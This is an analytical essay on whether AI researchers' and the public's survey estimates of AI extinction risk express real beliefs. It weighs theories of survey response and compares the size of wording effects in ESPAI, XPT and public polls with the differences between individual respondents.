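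Pierce and Rose also examined the head count behind the estimate that less than 20% of people had a real opinion on the question about power and housing. About 1,100 people took part in all three interviews. Around 640 of them said "don't know", "no opinion" or "depends" at least once, and the estimate counts all of them as having no attitude. Around 460 took a side every time, and under the black-and-white model, somewhat more than 200 of these had a real opinion. That is under 20% of everyone but nearly half of the people who always took a side. "It depends" may also be a sensible opinion. By Smith's count, such ambivalent answers made up 34% of the responses that took no side in 1956 and 41% in 1960.

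Achen (1975) estimated how much of the inconsistency came from vague questions and vague answer categories, and found that they accounted for nearly all of it. After he corrected for this vagueness, the people in the panel who had seemed to have no opinions appeared to have stable ones.

A simple version of such a correction assumes that everyone has an opinion and that each answer is that opinion plus some random error. The error weakens every correlation by the same factor, whether the interviews are two years apart or four, so dividing the four-year correlation by the two-year correlation cancels the error and leaves the stability of the opinions themselves. In the example above, that is 0.30/0.30 = 1, or perfect stability. In the example of gradual change, it is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30, which correctly indicates that opinions changed. The correction can therefore detect real change, but applied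 to the flat pattern that suggested coin-tossing to Converse, it implies that everyone's opinion is fixed, because it assumes that everyone has one.

Can Converse's sharper test separate the two accounts? Consider a third imaginary population, in which nobody tosses a coin. Of 1,000 people, 500 favour private business and 500 oppose it, and none of them ever changes their mind. But the question is so vague that each person gives the answer matching their opinion only about 77% of the time. The correlations for all three populations are:

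| Population | Over two years | Over four years | 1958 to 1960, among those who had switched | 1958 to 1960, among those who had not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 fixed opinions, 700 coin-tossers | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 opinions that gradually change | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 fixed opinions and a vague question | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.46 |

The test rules out gradual change, but it gives the same result whether 30% of people have an opinion or all of them do. When opinion splits evenly, researchers cannot distinguish these populations using three interviews with a two-sided question, however many people take part. (An uneven split provides slightly more information. According to Smith, a 1979 reanalysis by Robert Erikson rejected a literal reading of the black-and-white model.) Converse considered people who lean one way without always answering that way, but dismissed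 them as unnecessary to explain his data. They are unnecessary, but the correlations in the table don't rule them out.

Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) tried another remedy in *The Strength of Issues*. They averaged each person's answers to several questions on the same broad subject. Random errors partly cancel in an average, and they found widespread stability in the averaged answers. In the example with the vague question, opinion accounts for 0.30 of the variation in single answers and error for 0.70. Averaging ten equally vague questions reduces the variation from error to a tenth, 0.07, so the correlation between interviews rises to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.07), or 0.81.

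Coin-tossers can produce the same correlation, so it doesn't prove the critics right. Suppose that 300 people take the same side on all ten questions at every interview and that the other 700 toss a coin for each answer. The coin tosses mostly cancel out, so those 700 average scores fall near the middle and contribute little to the correlation, which again comes to 0.81. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2018) point out in *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”* that averaging reduces random noise from any source. It can't show whether the noise came from the question or from people who had no opinion.

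Freeder and colleagues looked instead at who gives the unstable answers. If the questions cause the instability, everyone's answers should be about equally unstable. If many people lack opinions, the instability should be concentrated among them. They used four economic policy questions from a US panel surveyed in 1972 and 1976. Averaging the four raised the correlation between the two years from 0.43 to 0.61. The correlation rose only modestly with general political knowledge, from 0.57 for the least knowledgeable fifth of respondents to 0.67 for the most knowledgeable.

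Knowing which presidential candidate was to the left of the other on a policy mattered much more. Among people who could say this correctly in both years and for all four policies, the correlation was 0.88. Among people who couldn't do so for any of the four, it was 0.36, even after averaging. From several panels in the United States and Britain, Freeder and colleagues conclude that only about 20% to 40% of people hold stable views on many policy issues.

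That supports Converse's claim about who is unstable, but not his claim that they answer as if tossing a coin, since the correlation in the least informed group would then have been about 0. The stable people were stable mainly when they agreed with their party, so some may just have been repeating its position. The dispute is not over. *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint*, which uses panels from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s and a more elaborate correction for error, finds a "surprising degree of preference stability" in all three periods.

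### What a one-time survey cannot show

Showing that a group of people has no opinion therefore takes a good deal of data. The surveyor has to ask the same people the same question at least three times, because two rounds can't separate a real change of mind from random fluctuation (Zaller and Feldman 1992). The surveyor also needs an independent way to identify the people who may lack an opinion, such as a test of relevant knowledge, and has to show that their answers remain unstable after averaging over several questions. Even then, they may have an opinion that is too broad to determine their answers, so it helps to check whether those answers follow from anything else they believe. If the survey offered an explicit "haven't thought about it" option, many of them could say so at the start.

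A one-time split sample can include that option, along with questions about knowledge and related beliefs, but it cannot provide the repeated answers. Each person sees only one version once, so the data cannot show the instability within a person's answers that the argument starts from.

The split sample does show a wording effect, which fits badly with the idea that people answer at random. Converse expected that if he reworded the question about power and housing to make it easier or harder to agree with, the people without opinions would still answer at random. Smith makes the same point about the influence of earlier questions: someone who guesses without taking in the question can't be swayed by its content. If 700 of 1,000 people answer by tossing a coin, new wording can affect the answers of at most the other 300. So if the phrase "human inability to control" really did raise researchers'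 probabilities, at least some of them had read it and thought it made a difference, which means they weren't answering at random, though they may have formed their opinion in that moment.

A change in the answer format, by contrast, can affect even people who have no idea at all. Someone who wants to look suitably unworried can type 2 into a box marked "%", or write a number in the millions after reading about lightning and newborns becoming president. The 600,000-fold drop is therefore much better evidence of answers with no opinion behind them than the step from 5% to 10%. But people with a firm sense of which dangers are worse but no number in mind could have produced the same drop, just as the people who compared causes of death put the cost of one at $910,000 or $8,900 depending on the standard they were given.

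## Can an answer be built on the spot and still express a belief?

Unlike a price for clean air, a probability of extinction concerns a fact outside the person who states it. Some statisticians who studied how to elicit probabilities from experts denied that experts look up an answer they already have, even about such facts. Their view conflicts with a possible argument for the no-belief reading, which is that if there is a fact of the matter, a person either has a view about it to look up and report, or has none and must invent one.

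Robert Winkler's *The Assessment of Prior Distributions in Bayesian Analysis* (1967) is about obtaining a "prior", the probabilities a person assigns before seeing new data. Winkler warned that people don't have a ready-made prior. They have knowledge, which takes careful thought to turn into numbers. Different ways of questioning may produce different numbers because they lead people to look at the problem differently. Winkler therefore expected something like wording effects even among people who knew their subject, and he did not conclude that they believed nothing.

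Shafer (1981), in *Constructive probability*, explains that people build a probability by comparing their evidence with a scale of standard examples, usually games of chance with known odds, and finding the example that best matches it in strength. Two dice come up double six with a probability of 1/36, or 2.8%. Someone who gives extinction from AI a probability of 2% judges that their evidence gives slightly less reason to expect it than a player has to expect double six on the next throw, without claiming that AI works like dice. Shafer thinks any vague beliefs people start with have no numerical precision and usually no definite structure. Ideally, the comparison teaches them so much that these beliefs become obsolete.

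Shafer rejects the objection that people's bets would reveal a number they already had. He argues that we accept fair bets on dice calmly because the odds are objective and no opponent can know more than we do, and that neither is true of ordinary evidence. Imagining a bet may help someone weigh what they know, but in that case it is helping them form the number.

A probability can be brand new and still express a belief, as long as the person's knowledge mainly determines it, so that they would have answered differently had they known different things about AI. This is a matter of degree, since the question can also influence the answer. People may also be unable to form an answer from what they know. Shafer says only that the assessor may find useful frequencies or causal models in the evidence, "Or perhaps he cannot." O'Hagan (2018), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, accepts that expert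 judgement is subjective but wants people to make it as carefully and scientifically as possible, which a researcher who spends a minute on the last page of a questionnaire hasn't done.

Winkler and Shafer therefore show that a constructed answer can still express a belief, but not that any particular survey answer does. Whether it does depends on how people construct their answers in practice. There are several accounts of how they do this, none devised with AI in mind.

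### Whatever reasons come to mind

The political scientists Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, start from considerations, which are reasons for favouring one side of an issue. Their theory has three axioms:

1. Most people hold opposing considerations on most issues.
2. People answer a survey question by averaging the considerations that are salient to them at that moment.
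3. Chance plays a part in which considerations come to mind, and recent thoughts have better odds.

Suppose that 80% of the considerations in someone's head favour more government spending and 20% favour less. If she answers from the first one that occurs to her, she will support more spending 80% of the time. The probability that she gives the same answer in two interviews is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. If five considerations come to mind each time and she goes with the majority, the probability rises to 89%. Her answers vary, but she has a stable leaning, and thinking more about the subject should make her answers more consistent.

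The theory also explains why earlier questions can change answers. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman describe, 37% of Americans would let communist reporters into the United States. When interviewers first asked whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters, the figure was 73%. The earlier question presumably reminded people of fairness, which they already cared about. The theory predicts that earlier questions will have less effect on people whose considerations all favor the same answer. Tourangeau and colleagues, whom Zaller and Feldman cite, found that earlier questions shifted answers by an average of 19 percentage points among people who had mixed feelings on an issue important to them, and did not shift other people's answers.

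For their main test, Zaller and Feldman used a 1987 survey that asked people the same policy questions twice, a month apart. Interviewers asked half of the sample what had gone through their minds as they answered. Among people whose remarks over the two interviews were evenly divided, 50% to 59% took the same side both times, depending on the question, which is close to the 50% that coin tosses would produce. Among those whose remarks all pointed the same way, 87% to 96% were that consistent.

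Only 7 to 11 people per question had evenly divided remarks. A more serious problem is that these people gave their reasons after their answers, so someone who switched sides for no reason could have made up a justification each time and would look ambivalent. The other half of the sample provides a partial check because they discussed the issue before answering. The pattern was weaker in that half but still visible, at 54% to 63% for people with evenly divided remarks and 73% to 88% for people with one-sided remarks.

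The theory also wrongly predicted that people who had to talk through the issue first would answer more consistently a month later, because they would have brought more considerations to mind. The least informed of them were less consistent than similarly uninformed people who had answered straight away. The comparison is not quite fair, because only the people who answered straight away could say they had no interest in the issue, which removed many of the least informed from that group. Even so, the result leaves the theory without direct evidence that more thought produces steadier answers.

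An AI researcher may well believe that companies test their systems before release, that nobody has shown how to control a machine smarter than its makers, and that past predictions of doom have a poor record. If a question includes the words "human inability to control", the researcher is more likely to think of the control problem and so give a higher probability. They have worked out the answer on the spot, but from things they already believed. Zaller and Feldman take the same middle position on political opinions. They agree with Converse that vague questions are not the main problem, but they deny that people whose answers fluctuate are mostly guessing.

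### A handful of imagined futures

Unlike a policy question, which offers two sides to choose between, a probability question asks for a quantity. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, propose that people estimate the probability of an event by calling cases to mind and noting how many include the event. In their example, someone wondering about their chances in a fairground game of throwing balls at coconuts can remember earlier throws or imagine new ones. Human extinction has never happened, so people estimating the probability that AI will cause it would have to imagine the cases.

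Suppose that one in ten of the futures a researcher imagines ends in an AI catastrophe. When a surveyor asks for a probability, she imagines ten futures and reports the share that ended badly. Here is how often she would give each answer:

| Catastrophes in ten imagined futures | Her answer | How often |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 35% |
| One | 10% | 39% |
| Two | 20% | 19% |
| Three or more | 30% or higher | 7% |

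If the surveyor came back a month later and she imagined ten new futures, she would repeat her first answer only about 31% of the time. But she has a belief that no single answer reveals, because her understanding of AI has not changed and the average of many answers would approach 10%.

Taking the share at face value would be rash with so few cases. Ten imagined futures without a catastrophe don't make a catastrophe impossible. Zhu and colleagues therefore suggest that people pull their estimates towards the middle. If *k* of *n* cases end badly, the answer is

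(*k* + β) / (*n* + 2β),

where β sets the strength of the pull. They estimated a β of 0.27 from how often British English speakers use phrases for different probabilities. With that value, the researcher would answer 2.6% if none of her ten futures ended in catastrophe and 12% if one did. (So an answer of 2% or 3% could come from someone who had not imagined a single catastrophe.)

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, reach a similar result with a different model. In it, a person counts cases in memory but misreads each one with a small probability *d*. If the true share of bad cases is *P*, the average answer is *P* + *d* − 2*dP*. With a 5% chance of misreading, someone whose memory supports a probability of 1% will answer 5.9% on average. The errors are random, but they push small probabilities upwards because there are far more harmless cases to misread as bad than bad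 cases to misread as harmless.

Their evidence comes from combining judgements so that the errors should cancel. For any two events A and B, probability theory requires that

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0.

Misreading adds *d* to each of the four terms, but two terms are positive and two are negative, so the additions cancel. The −2*dP* parts cancel too. In two experiments, people's separate judgements were biased, but this combination averaged close to zero, which suggests that an orderly state underlies the noisy answers. However, people who picked all four numbers at random from the same distribution would also average zero, so the cancellation is evidence against guessing only if the separate judgements also differ sensibly from one event to another.

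Random misreading can't explain why a group would give loss of control a higher probability than all AI advances together. In the model, the average answer always rises with the true share, so the average for a part can't exceed the average for the whole. But the wording can affect which cases come to mind. Zhu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people estimated that four pages of a novel contained more seven-letter words ending in "-ing" than seven-letter words with "n" in sixth place. Every seven-letter word ending in "-ing" has "n" in sixth place, but the "-ing" description makes examples much easier to think of. "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" may likewise make it easier to picture how things could go wrong than "future AI advances" does.

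Whether the result counts as a belief depends on where the imagined futures come from. If a researcher's knowledge of machine learning shapes them, the answer expresses that knowledge. If they come from films, the answer still expresses what the person expects, but readers have less reason to trust it.

### A range with no number inside it

Someone with an imprecise credence of 1% to 15% in an AI catastrophe can answer 5% or 10% without changing their mind, so the question's wording may determine which number they give.

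Shafer describes a formal version, in which people make only the judgements that their evidence supports, such as "A is more likely than B" or "the chance is at least 1%". Many probability distributions may satisfy all of these judgements. The lowest value that any of them gives to an event is its lower probability, here 1%. (He prefers his own theory of "belief functions", in which a person's degrees of belief in a claim and in its negation can add up to less than one. Someone with no evidence either way can give zero to both.)

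There is good evidence that people have ranges in mind when they give single numbers. In *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?*, Pamela Giustinelli, Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari asked older Americans for their chances of developing dementia, and then whether the answer was exact, rounded or a range. Nearly half had a range, and almost a third of those with a precise probability had rounded it. Many fewer gave ranges when they estimated their chances of needing long-term care supposing that they did, or did not, have dementia. The ranges therefore seem to reflect missing knowledge, not just a dislike of precise answers.

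The follow-up questions also showed that people's first answers tended to be higher than their answers on reflection for small probabilities and lower for large ones, a pattern the sampling models also imply. If about half of older Americans have no precise probability for a common illness, it would be surprising if most AI researchers had one for human extinction.

Some theorists think it can be more rational to hold a range of probabilities, or none at all, than a single one. *All statistical conclusions require assumptions* (2019), a statistics blog post, discusses an argument by the economists Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler that when information is lacking, the choice of a prior is arbitrary, so it is more rational to admit that one can't form a prior than to pretend otherwise. The post objects that every statistical conclusion needs assumptions, so priors are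 not special. That is a fair defence of using a prior in an analysis, but it doesn't show that anyone already believed the prior.

A range has to exclude something, though. A credence from 1% to 15% rules out both one in a million and 40%. A wider range rules out less, and a range from 0% to 100% is no different from having no opinion. So no sharp line separates imprecise credence from the no-belief reading, and anyone who explains a wording effect by a range needs to say how wide it is. The range from 1% to 15% spans 2.9 in log-odds, which easily covers the step from 5% to 10% (0.75). People may also construct the ends of the range when asked, in which case a new wording might move those too.

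### Orderly answers at an arbitrary level

The economists and psychologists Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec described a different mixture of belief and invention in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003). Students at MIT wrote down the last two digits of their social security numbers, then said whether they would pay that many dollars for each of several products and what the most they would pay was. The 20% of students with the highest digits offered about $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and the 20% with the lowest offered about $16. Yet nearly all the students valued the keyboard more than a trackball and a highly rated wine more than an ordinary one.

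The social security number set the overall level of the students' prices, but their own tastes determined how they ranked the items. In another experiment, people were offered payment to listen to an unpleasant noise, and the first price they considered kept influencing them even after the experimenters introduced other prices. When their later answers looked consistent, they were consistent with an arbitrary starting price.

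It is unclear how strong the anchoring effect is. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis re-examined it in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* and found very weak effects for common goods and none for lotteries. Lotteries have stated odds and prizes, so people may need an anchor less to value them than to estimate the probability of extinction, which has no stated odds.

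Applied to AI risk, the account implies that someone can believe AI is more dangerous than asteroids and less dangerous than engineered viruses without having a view on whether the danger from AI is 5% or 0.05%. A first question that mentions large numbers will raise all their answers, and one that mentions lightning will lower them, but the ranking should stay the same. Their percentage is arbitrary in roughly the way the no-belief reading supposes, but they still have an opinion about how AI risk compares with other risks.

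### A number that stands for a phrase

People also use numbers as figures of speech. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?* (1999) that many people who answer 50% to a probability question mean that they have no idea. Someone who gives that answer about AI is not necessarily alarmed, but a surveyor who takes it literally will record a very high estimate.

Low numbers may work in a similar way. A person may think an AI catastrophe is possible but not expect one, and write "5%" or "1 in 10,000" depending on how the question is worded. If the survey had asked for an answer in words instead of numbers, that person might have given the same one each time.

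Whether an answer expresses a belief depends partly on how the respondent interprets the question. *Construal Processes in Preference Assessment*, by Fischhoff, Welch and Frederick, points out that respondents add or ignore details to make a task answerable, so they may evaluate something other than what the researcher proposed. The paper is about preferences, but a respondent could just as easily turn "What is the probability of extinction?" into "How seriously should people take this?" and pick a number that sounds right.

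*How We Do Things with Surveys*, an essay on political polling, takes the idea further and treats answers as acts that can do more than report what is in someone's mind. In its example, a keen voter crashes his car while rushing to the polls, doesn't vote, and later says in a survey that he did. His answer is false, but he may be trying to convey, accurately, that he is the sort of person who votes. An AI researcher might similarly choose 10% over 1% to show concern, or 0% to show impatience with the subject. According to the essay, though, reporting what is in one's mind is still almost certainly the most important thing respondents do.

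### What each account predicts

Under each account, people construct their answers, but the accounts differ on what would happen if a surveyor changed the question, repeated it, or asked for comparisons or a range.

| Account | New wording or format | Same question again | Comparing several risks | Asking for a range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting considerations | Answers move when the wording brings new reasons to mind, mainly among people with mixed reasons | Answers vary around a stable average | The order mostly holds, but a newly prominent reason can change it | Wider for people with mixed reasons |
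| Mental samples | Answers move when the wording makes some cases easier to imagine | Answers vary by chance, and averaging them helps | The order holds on average, with chance reversals between similar risks | Wider when few cases come to mind |
| Imprecise credence | Answers move, but only within the range | Answers vary within the range | The order holds where the ranges do not overlap | The same range under every wording |
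| Coherent arbitrariness | The level follows an early number or example | Answers stay near the first one | The order holds at every level | The range moves with the level |
| Number as a phrase | The number changes with the format, but a verbal answer would not | Answers are steady within a format | Risks that get the same phrase get similar numbers | The range depends on how the format expresses the phrase |
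| No belief | The meaning of the words has no effect, but the format or a suggested number may have a large one | Answers are unrelated, unless people remember them | No order beyond what logic requires | Anything from 0% to 100%, or no answer |

These predictions are for pure cases, and one person may fit several rows. Someone could imagine a few futures, find no catastrophe among them, think "unlikely" and write 5%. The prediction about ranges in the row for mental samples is also less settled than it looks, although *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, 2023) extends the sampling approach to confidence intervals.

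The surveys of AI researchers mostly vary the wording, which helps least in distinguishing the accounts. Conflicting considerations, mental samples and imprecise credence explain a modest shift caused by the words "human inability to control" about equally well. Asking people for a range in both percentages and odds would reveal more. If they gave 1% to 15% and about 1 in 100 to 1 in 7, their range would not depend on the format. If the two ranges did not even overlap, that would be strong evidence against imprecise credence.

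### The trouble with one in thirty million

The drop in the public's median from 2% to 1 in 30 million is hard to reconcile with imprecise credence. A range covering both figures would span 13.3 in log-odds, more than four times the span from 1% to 15%. One in 30 million is roughly the chance of tossing 25 heads in a row. Someone who thinks that figure and 2% describe their belief equally well believes little more than that extinction is not highly probable.

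The sampling models do even worse. With a β of 0.27, someone who imagined no catastrophes at all would need to imagine about eight million futures before answering 1 in 30 million. In Costello and Watts's model, the average answer for an unlikely event cannot fall below the rate of misreading, so people would have to misread fewer than one case in 30 million to give an average answer that low. Both models could still hold if people stopped sampling when they saw the list of examples and compared extinction directly with lightning or a future president, but then sampling would no longer explain the answer.

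Conflicting considerations do not explain the 600,000-fold drop in people's answers well, because the odds of being struck by lightning are not a reason for or against expecting an AI catastrophe. The examples might have reminded people that most frightening things never happen, but that reminder would have to outweigh everything else they thought about AI to lower their answers that much.

The change in answers also poses some difficulty for Shafer's view. The list of examples gave people the kind of scale he thinks a numerical judgement needs, so the new answers might be better constructed than the old ones. But 1 in 50 was available on both scales. Anyone who had carefully matched their evidence to it the first time should have chosen it again, so at least one of the two answers did not come from a careful comparison.

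Three explanations remain: coherent arbitrariness, numbers that stand for phrases, and the absence of a belief. Coherent arbitrariness fits the change in level, but it has some difficulty explaining why the change came after the same sample had already given percentages, since a first answer is supposed to influence later ones. The second explanation avoids this difficulty, because "very unlikely" can be written as 2% on one form and 1 in 30 million on another.

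The results also fit people having no belief about AI risk. The comparison between AI and all causes together is weaker evidence against this than it appears, because anyone who knows that a part can't exceed the whole will give AI the lower figure, even if they have never thought about AI. Checking whether people ranked AI, nuclear war, engineered viruses and asteroids in the same order in both formats would be more informative, because logic alone doesn't determine that order. The drop occurred among members of the public, so AI researchers may still base their answers on considerations, imagined futures or a range.

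## Are wording effects small next to the differences between people?

For AI researchers answering a question about extinction, they are. Asking about "human inability to control" AI instead of "future AI advances" moved the median from 5% to 10%, while researchers who saw identical wording differed by several times that much. On the question of when machines will do every job, however, the wording effect is about as large as the differences between people. Among the public, the switch from percentages to "1 in X" had an even larger effect. So the premise that wording moves the answers "only a little", on which the real-disagreement reading rests, is true of some surveys and false of others. (Whether the differences between people are disagreement or noise is a separate matter.)

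### Percentage points or log-odds

The shift measures the effect of wording as the difference between the medians of two groups who got different versions of a question. The spread measures how much people differ as the distance between a low and a high answer among those who got the same version, such as the 25th and 75th percentiles, which enclose the middle half of the group.

Almost any wording effect on a small probability will look small in percentage points, because a median that starts at 2% can't fall by more than two points. Measured this way, the public's 600,000-fold drop is smaller than the researchers' change from 5% to 10%. It is far smaller than the spread among the XPT's AI experts, the middle half of whom ranged from 0.25% to 12%, or nearly twelve points.

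Log-odds don't have this problem, and they are a good way to measure beliefs because the distance between two answers shows how much evidence it would take to get from one to the other. Suppose a researcher learns something that is ten times as likely in a world heading for an AI catastrophe as in a world that isn't. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, she should multiply her odds by ten. That adds 2.3 to her log-odds whether she started at one in a million or at 50%. Getting from 5% to 10% takes one clue that is about twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming, while getting from 1 in 30 million to 2% takes nearly six independent clues that are each ten times as likely.

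Adamczewski makes a related point about the smooth curves that the ESPAI team fitted to people's forecasts. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. The error is only ten percentage points, but it multiplies the odds by 777, enough to turn a 50% chance into one above 99.8%.

Log-odds have the opposite fault of exaggerating the differences between tiny answers. One in a billion is about as far from one in a trillion as 0.1% is from 50%, though few people could say which of the two tiny figures they meant. An answer of 0% is infinitely far from every other answer. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, found that seven of the 163 forecasts for AI were exactly zero, six of them from superforecasters. He supposes that these forecasters meant "astronomically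 low", and leaves their zeros out of his averages.

Ranks provide a check that doesn't depend on the scale. The wording effect is small next to the spread between people if the median answer to one version would also fall near the middle of the answers to the other, and large if it would fall near the top or bottom.

### Extinction, among researchers

Grace and colleagues published these figures for the three extinction questions in the 2023 ESPAI. The standard deviation measures how far answers typically lie from their mean.

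| Version | Respondents | Mean | Standard deviation | Median | Width of the middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 16.2% | 23 points | 5% | 19 points |
| "human inability to control" | 661 | 19.4% | 26 points | 10% | 29 points |
| "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 14.4% | 22.2 points | 5% | 19.9 points |

The widths and medians narrow down where the middle half begins and ends. For the first version, the lower end must be between 0% and the median of 5%, so the upper end must be between 19% and 24%. The obvious pair of round numbers is 1% and 20%, which are 3.2 apart in log-odds. The smallest possible spread in log-odds is 1.8, between 5% and 24%.

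The shift between the first two medians is 0.75. That is about a quarter of the likely spread, and less than half of the smallest possible one. (The middle half of the XPT's AI experts spans 4.0, which makes the shift look smaller still. But those experts were taking part in a different exercise, with a question about extinction alone and a deadline of 2100, so ESPAI's own spread is the better yardstick.)

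The wording effect is also small when measured by rank. Of the researchers who got the "future AI advances" version, 53% answered less than 10%, so the median answer about loss of control, 10%, would have ranked only a little above the middle of that group.

The means and standard deviations also allow a calculation that covers everyone, including people outside the middle half. It gives the share of all the variation in answers that goes with the version of the question:

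share = *B* / (*B* + *W*), where *B* = Σ *n*ⱼ(*m*ⱼ − *m*)² and *W* = Σ (*n*ⱼ − 1)*s*ⱼ².

Here *n*ⱼ, *m*ⱼ and *s*ⱼ are the number of respondents, the mean and the standard deviation for version *j*, and *m* is the mean of all the answers, 16.6%. *B* is the variation there would be if everyone gave the mean answer for their version. *W* is the variation among people who got the same version. If wording explained all the variation, *W* would be zero and the share would be 100%.

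With the figures in the table, *B* is about 8,600 and *W* about 1,467,000, so the share is 0.6%. If the wording had no effect, luck in who got which version would still produce a share of about 0.08% on average. The effect therefore seems to be real, but knowing which version a researcher saw would barely help anyone guess their answer. Part of the 0.6% is a legitimate response to the deadline in one version. For the two undated versions alone, the share is 0.4%.

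The same figures strengthen the case that the two undated versions really conflict. Chance could explain the gap at the 10% line, but it would produce a gap as large as the one between the means of 16.2% and 19.4% less than 1% of the time. The answers about loss of control seem too high for something that is only part of the overall risk, but the excess is small compared with the differences between researchers.

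The 0.6% needs some care because it is based on percentage points. On that scale, an answer of 90% adds about 22 times as much to the variation as an answer of 1%, and whether a sceptic says 1% or 0.001% hardly affects the result. On a rough conversion to log-odds, the version would account for about 2% of the variation if the answers to each undated version followed a bell curve whose middle half was 3.2 wide, and about 7% if the spread were as small as possible.

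A more serious limitation is that opposite shifts cancel out in a split sample. If the words about control doubled the odds for half the researchers and halved them for the rest, the median might barely move, and the calculation would count all of those shifts as differences between people. The 0.6% figure could therefore considerably understate how much the wording affects individuals.

There are some signs that it did not affect everyone alike. The 29-point width for loss of control fits a middle half from 1% to 30%, compared with 1% to 20% for AI advances in general. If every researcher's log-odds had risen by 0.75, the lower figure would have gone from 1% to 2%, and the upper one from 20% to about 35%. Perhaps people who think extinction very unlikely give 1% under either wording. (Or perhaps so many answers pile up at 1% that the lower figure stays put while some people move.)

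The deadline may have lowered the low estimates, even though the median stayed at 5%. With the deadline, the middle half of estimates spanned 19.9 points, which fits a range from 0.1% to 20%. If that was the range, its lower end was a tenth of what it was without a deadline, a shift of 2.3 in log-odds.

### When machines will do everything

Describing full automation by tasks (HLMI) rather than by occupations (FAOL) had a far larger effect. These are the raw answers from 2023, as Adamczewski tabulates them. The middle 70% of each group falls between the values in the outer columns.

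| Question | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of HLMI within 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| Chance of FAOL within 20 years | 0% | 2% | 30% |
| Years until a 50% chance of HLMI | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| Years until a 50% chance of FAOL | 20 | 70 | 200 |

For 20 years ahead, the HLMI and FAOL medians are 3.0 apart in log-odds. The middle 70% of HLMI answers spans 4.3, which is wider than that shift. If the answers followed a bell curve, the middle half would span 2.8, slightly less than the shift. The FAOL spread can't be expressed in log-odds, because at least 15% of that group answered 0%.

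A typical researcher from either group would rank near the edge of the other. The median answer for HLMI, 30%, is the 85th percentile for FAOL, and the median for FAOL, 2%, is below the 15th percentile for HLMI. The pattern is the same among respondents who gave years instead of probabilities. Their median of 70 years for FAOL is later than the 85th percentile for HLMI, and their median of 20 years for HLMI is the 15th percentile for FAOL. On the same rough bell-curve assumption, which question people were asked accounts for around 30% of the variation in the 20-year answers, compared with about 2% for the extinction questions.

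Pooling the two groups therefore overstates how much researchers disagree. In Adamczewski's combined estimate, the middle half of experts give full automation by 2048 a chance between 1% and 60%, which he describes as "substantial disagreement". Much of that range probably does reflect disagreement, since answers vary widely within each group. But some of it comes from asking some people about tasks and others about occupations.

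Whether respondents gave probabilities or years made less difference for HLMI. The gap between 30% and 50% at 20 years is 0.85 in log odds, about a fifth of the spread in the table. For retail sales jobs, the effect was much larger relative to the spread. The fixed-years group disagreed widely about 2043, with the middle half of their answers running from 30% to 90%. Yet their median for 2073 was a 90% chance, and more than 85% of the fixed-probabilities group expected the chance to reach 90% before then. So the size of a wording effect relative to the differences between people can vary even for the same change of form in the same survey.

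### The public

The switch to "1 in X" moved the public's median by 13.3 in log-odds. That is more than the largest possible difference between two people who type whole numbers from 1 to 99 into a percentage box, since 1% and 99% are 9.2 apart. People who typed 0 or a long decimal fall outside that range, and a large number of them would widen the spread considerably.

Other surveys give some idea of how much the public differs when everyone answers in percentages. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* estimates that American adults give extinction from AI by 2100 a mean probability of 26% and a median of 15%. (CAIS is the Center for AI Safety, which published a statement on extinction risk in 2023.) The most common answer in the earlier Rethink Priorities survey was 1%. The gap between that answer and the median of 15% is 2.9 in log-odds, and half of the answers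 were above the median. This is a wide spread, but far smaller than 13.3.

The new format moved the public's median about as far as the distance between one of the XPT's most worried forecasters and one of its most sceptical, even though the tournament included some extreme sceptics. Grilo expresses the XPT forecasts as a risk per year. Converted back to the whole period up to 2100, and leaving out the zeros, the 5th percentile for extinction from AI is about one in a million and the 95th is about 37%. Those figures are 13.3 apart in log-odds, which matches the shift in the public's median. The match is a coincidence, since the shift and the spread come from different groups, but it conveys the size of the effect.

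So we can't assume that wording matters little when arguing that the public's answers reflect real disagreement. That assumption does hold for researchers' estimates of extinction risk, as long as they answer in percentages. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that a "similar effect might apply" to their respondents, who never saw the 1-in-X format.

### Differences between groups

People often cite these surveys to compare groups, which differ much less than individuals do. In the XPT, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. Grace and colleagues also list medians of 2% for the experts on nuclear weapons and biological risks and 4.75% for the general experts on existential risk.

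The gap between superforecasters and AI experts is 2.1 in log-odds, almost three times the step from 5% to 10%. The median AI expert was also more worried than three-quarters of the superforecasters, whose 75th percentile was 1% according to Narayanan and Kapoor's blog AI as Normal Technology. A wording effect the size of the one in the ESPAI extinction questions wouldn't close a gap like that, but one as large as the effect between HLMI and FAOL could.

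The XPT's groups were also small, so their medians are uncertain. Grace and colleagues quote a 95% confidence interval of 0.49% to 10% for the AI experts' median and 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters'. The AI experts' interval spans 3.1 in log-odds, so a wording effect of 0.75 among them would have been hard to notice.

The way analysts summarise a group matters too. Grilo compared several common averages of the forecasts for AI and found that the highest was 22 times the lowest. That is far more than the doubling between the two ESPAI medians, though far less than the ratio of 489,000 between his 95th and 5th percentiles for yearly risk. (The corresponding ratio for nuclear war was 5,760, so the forecasters were closer together on a danger with a longer history.)

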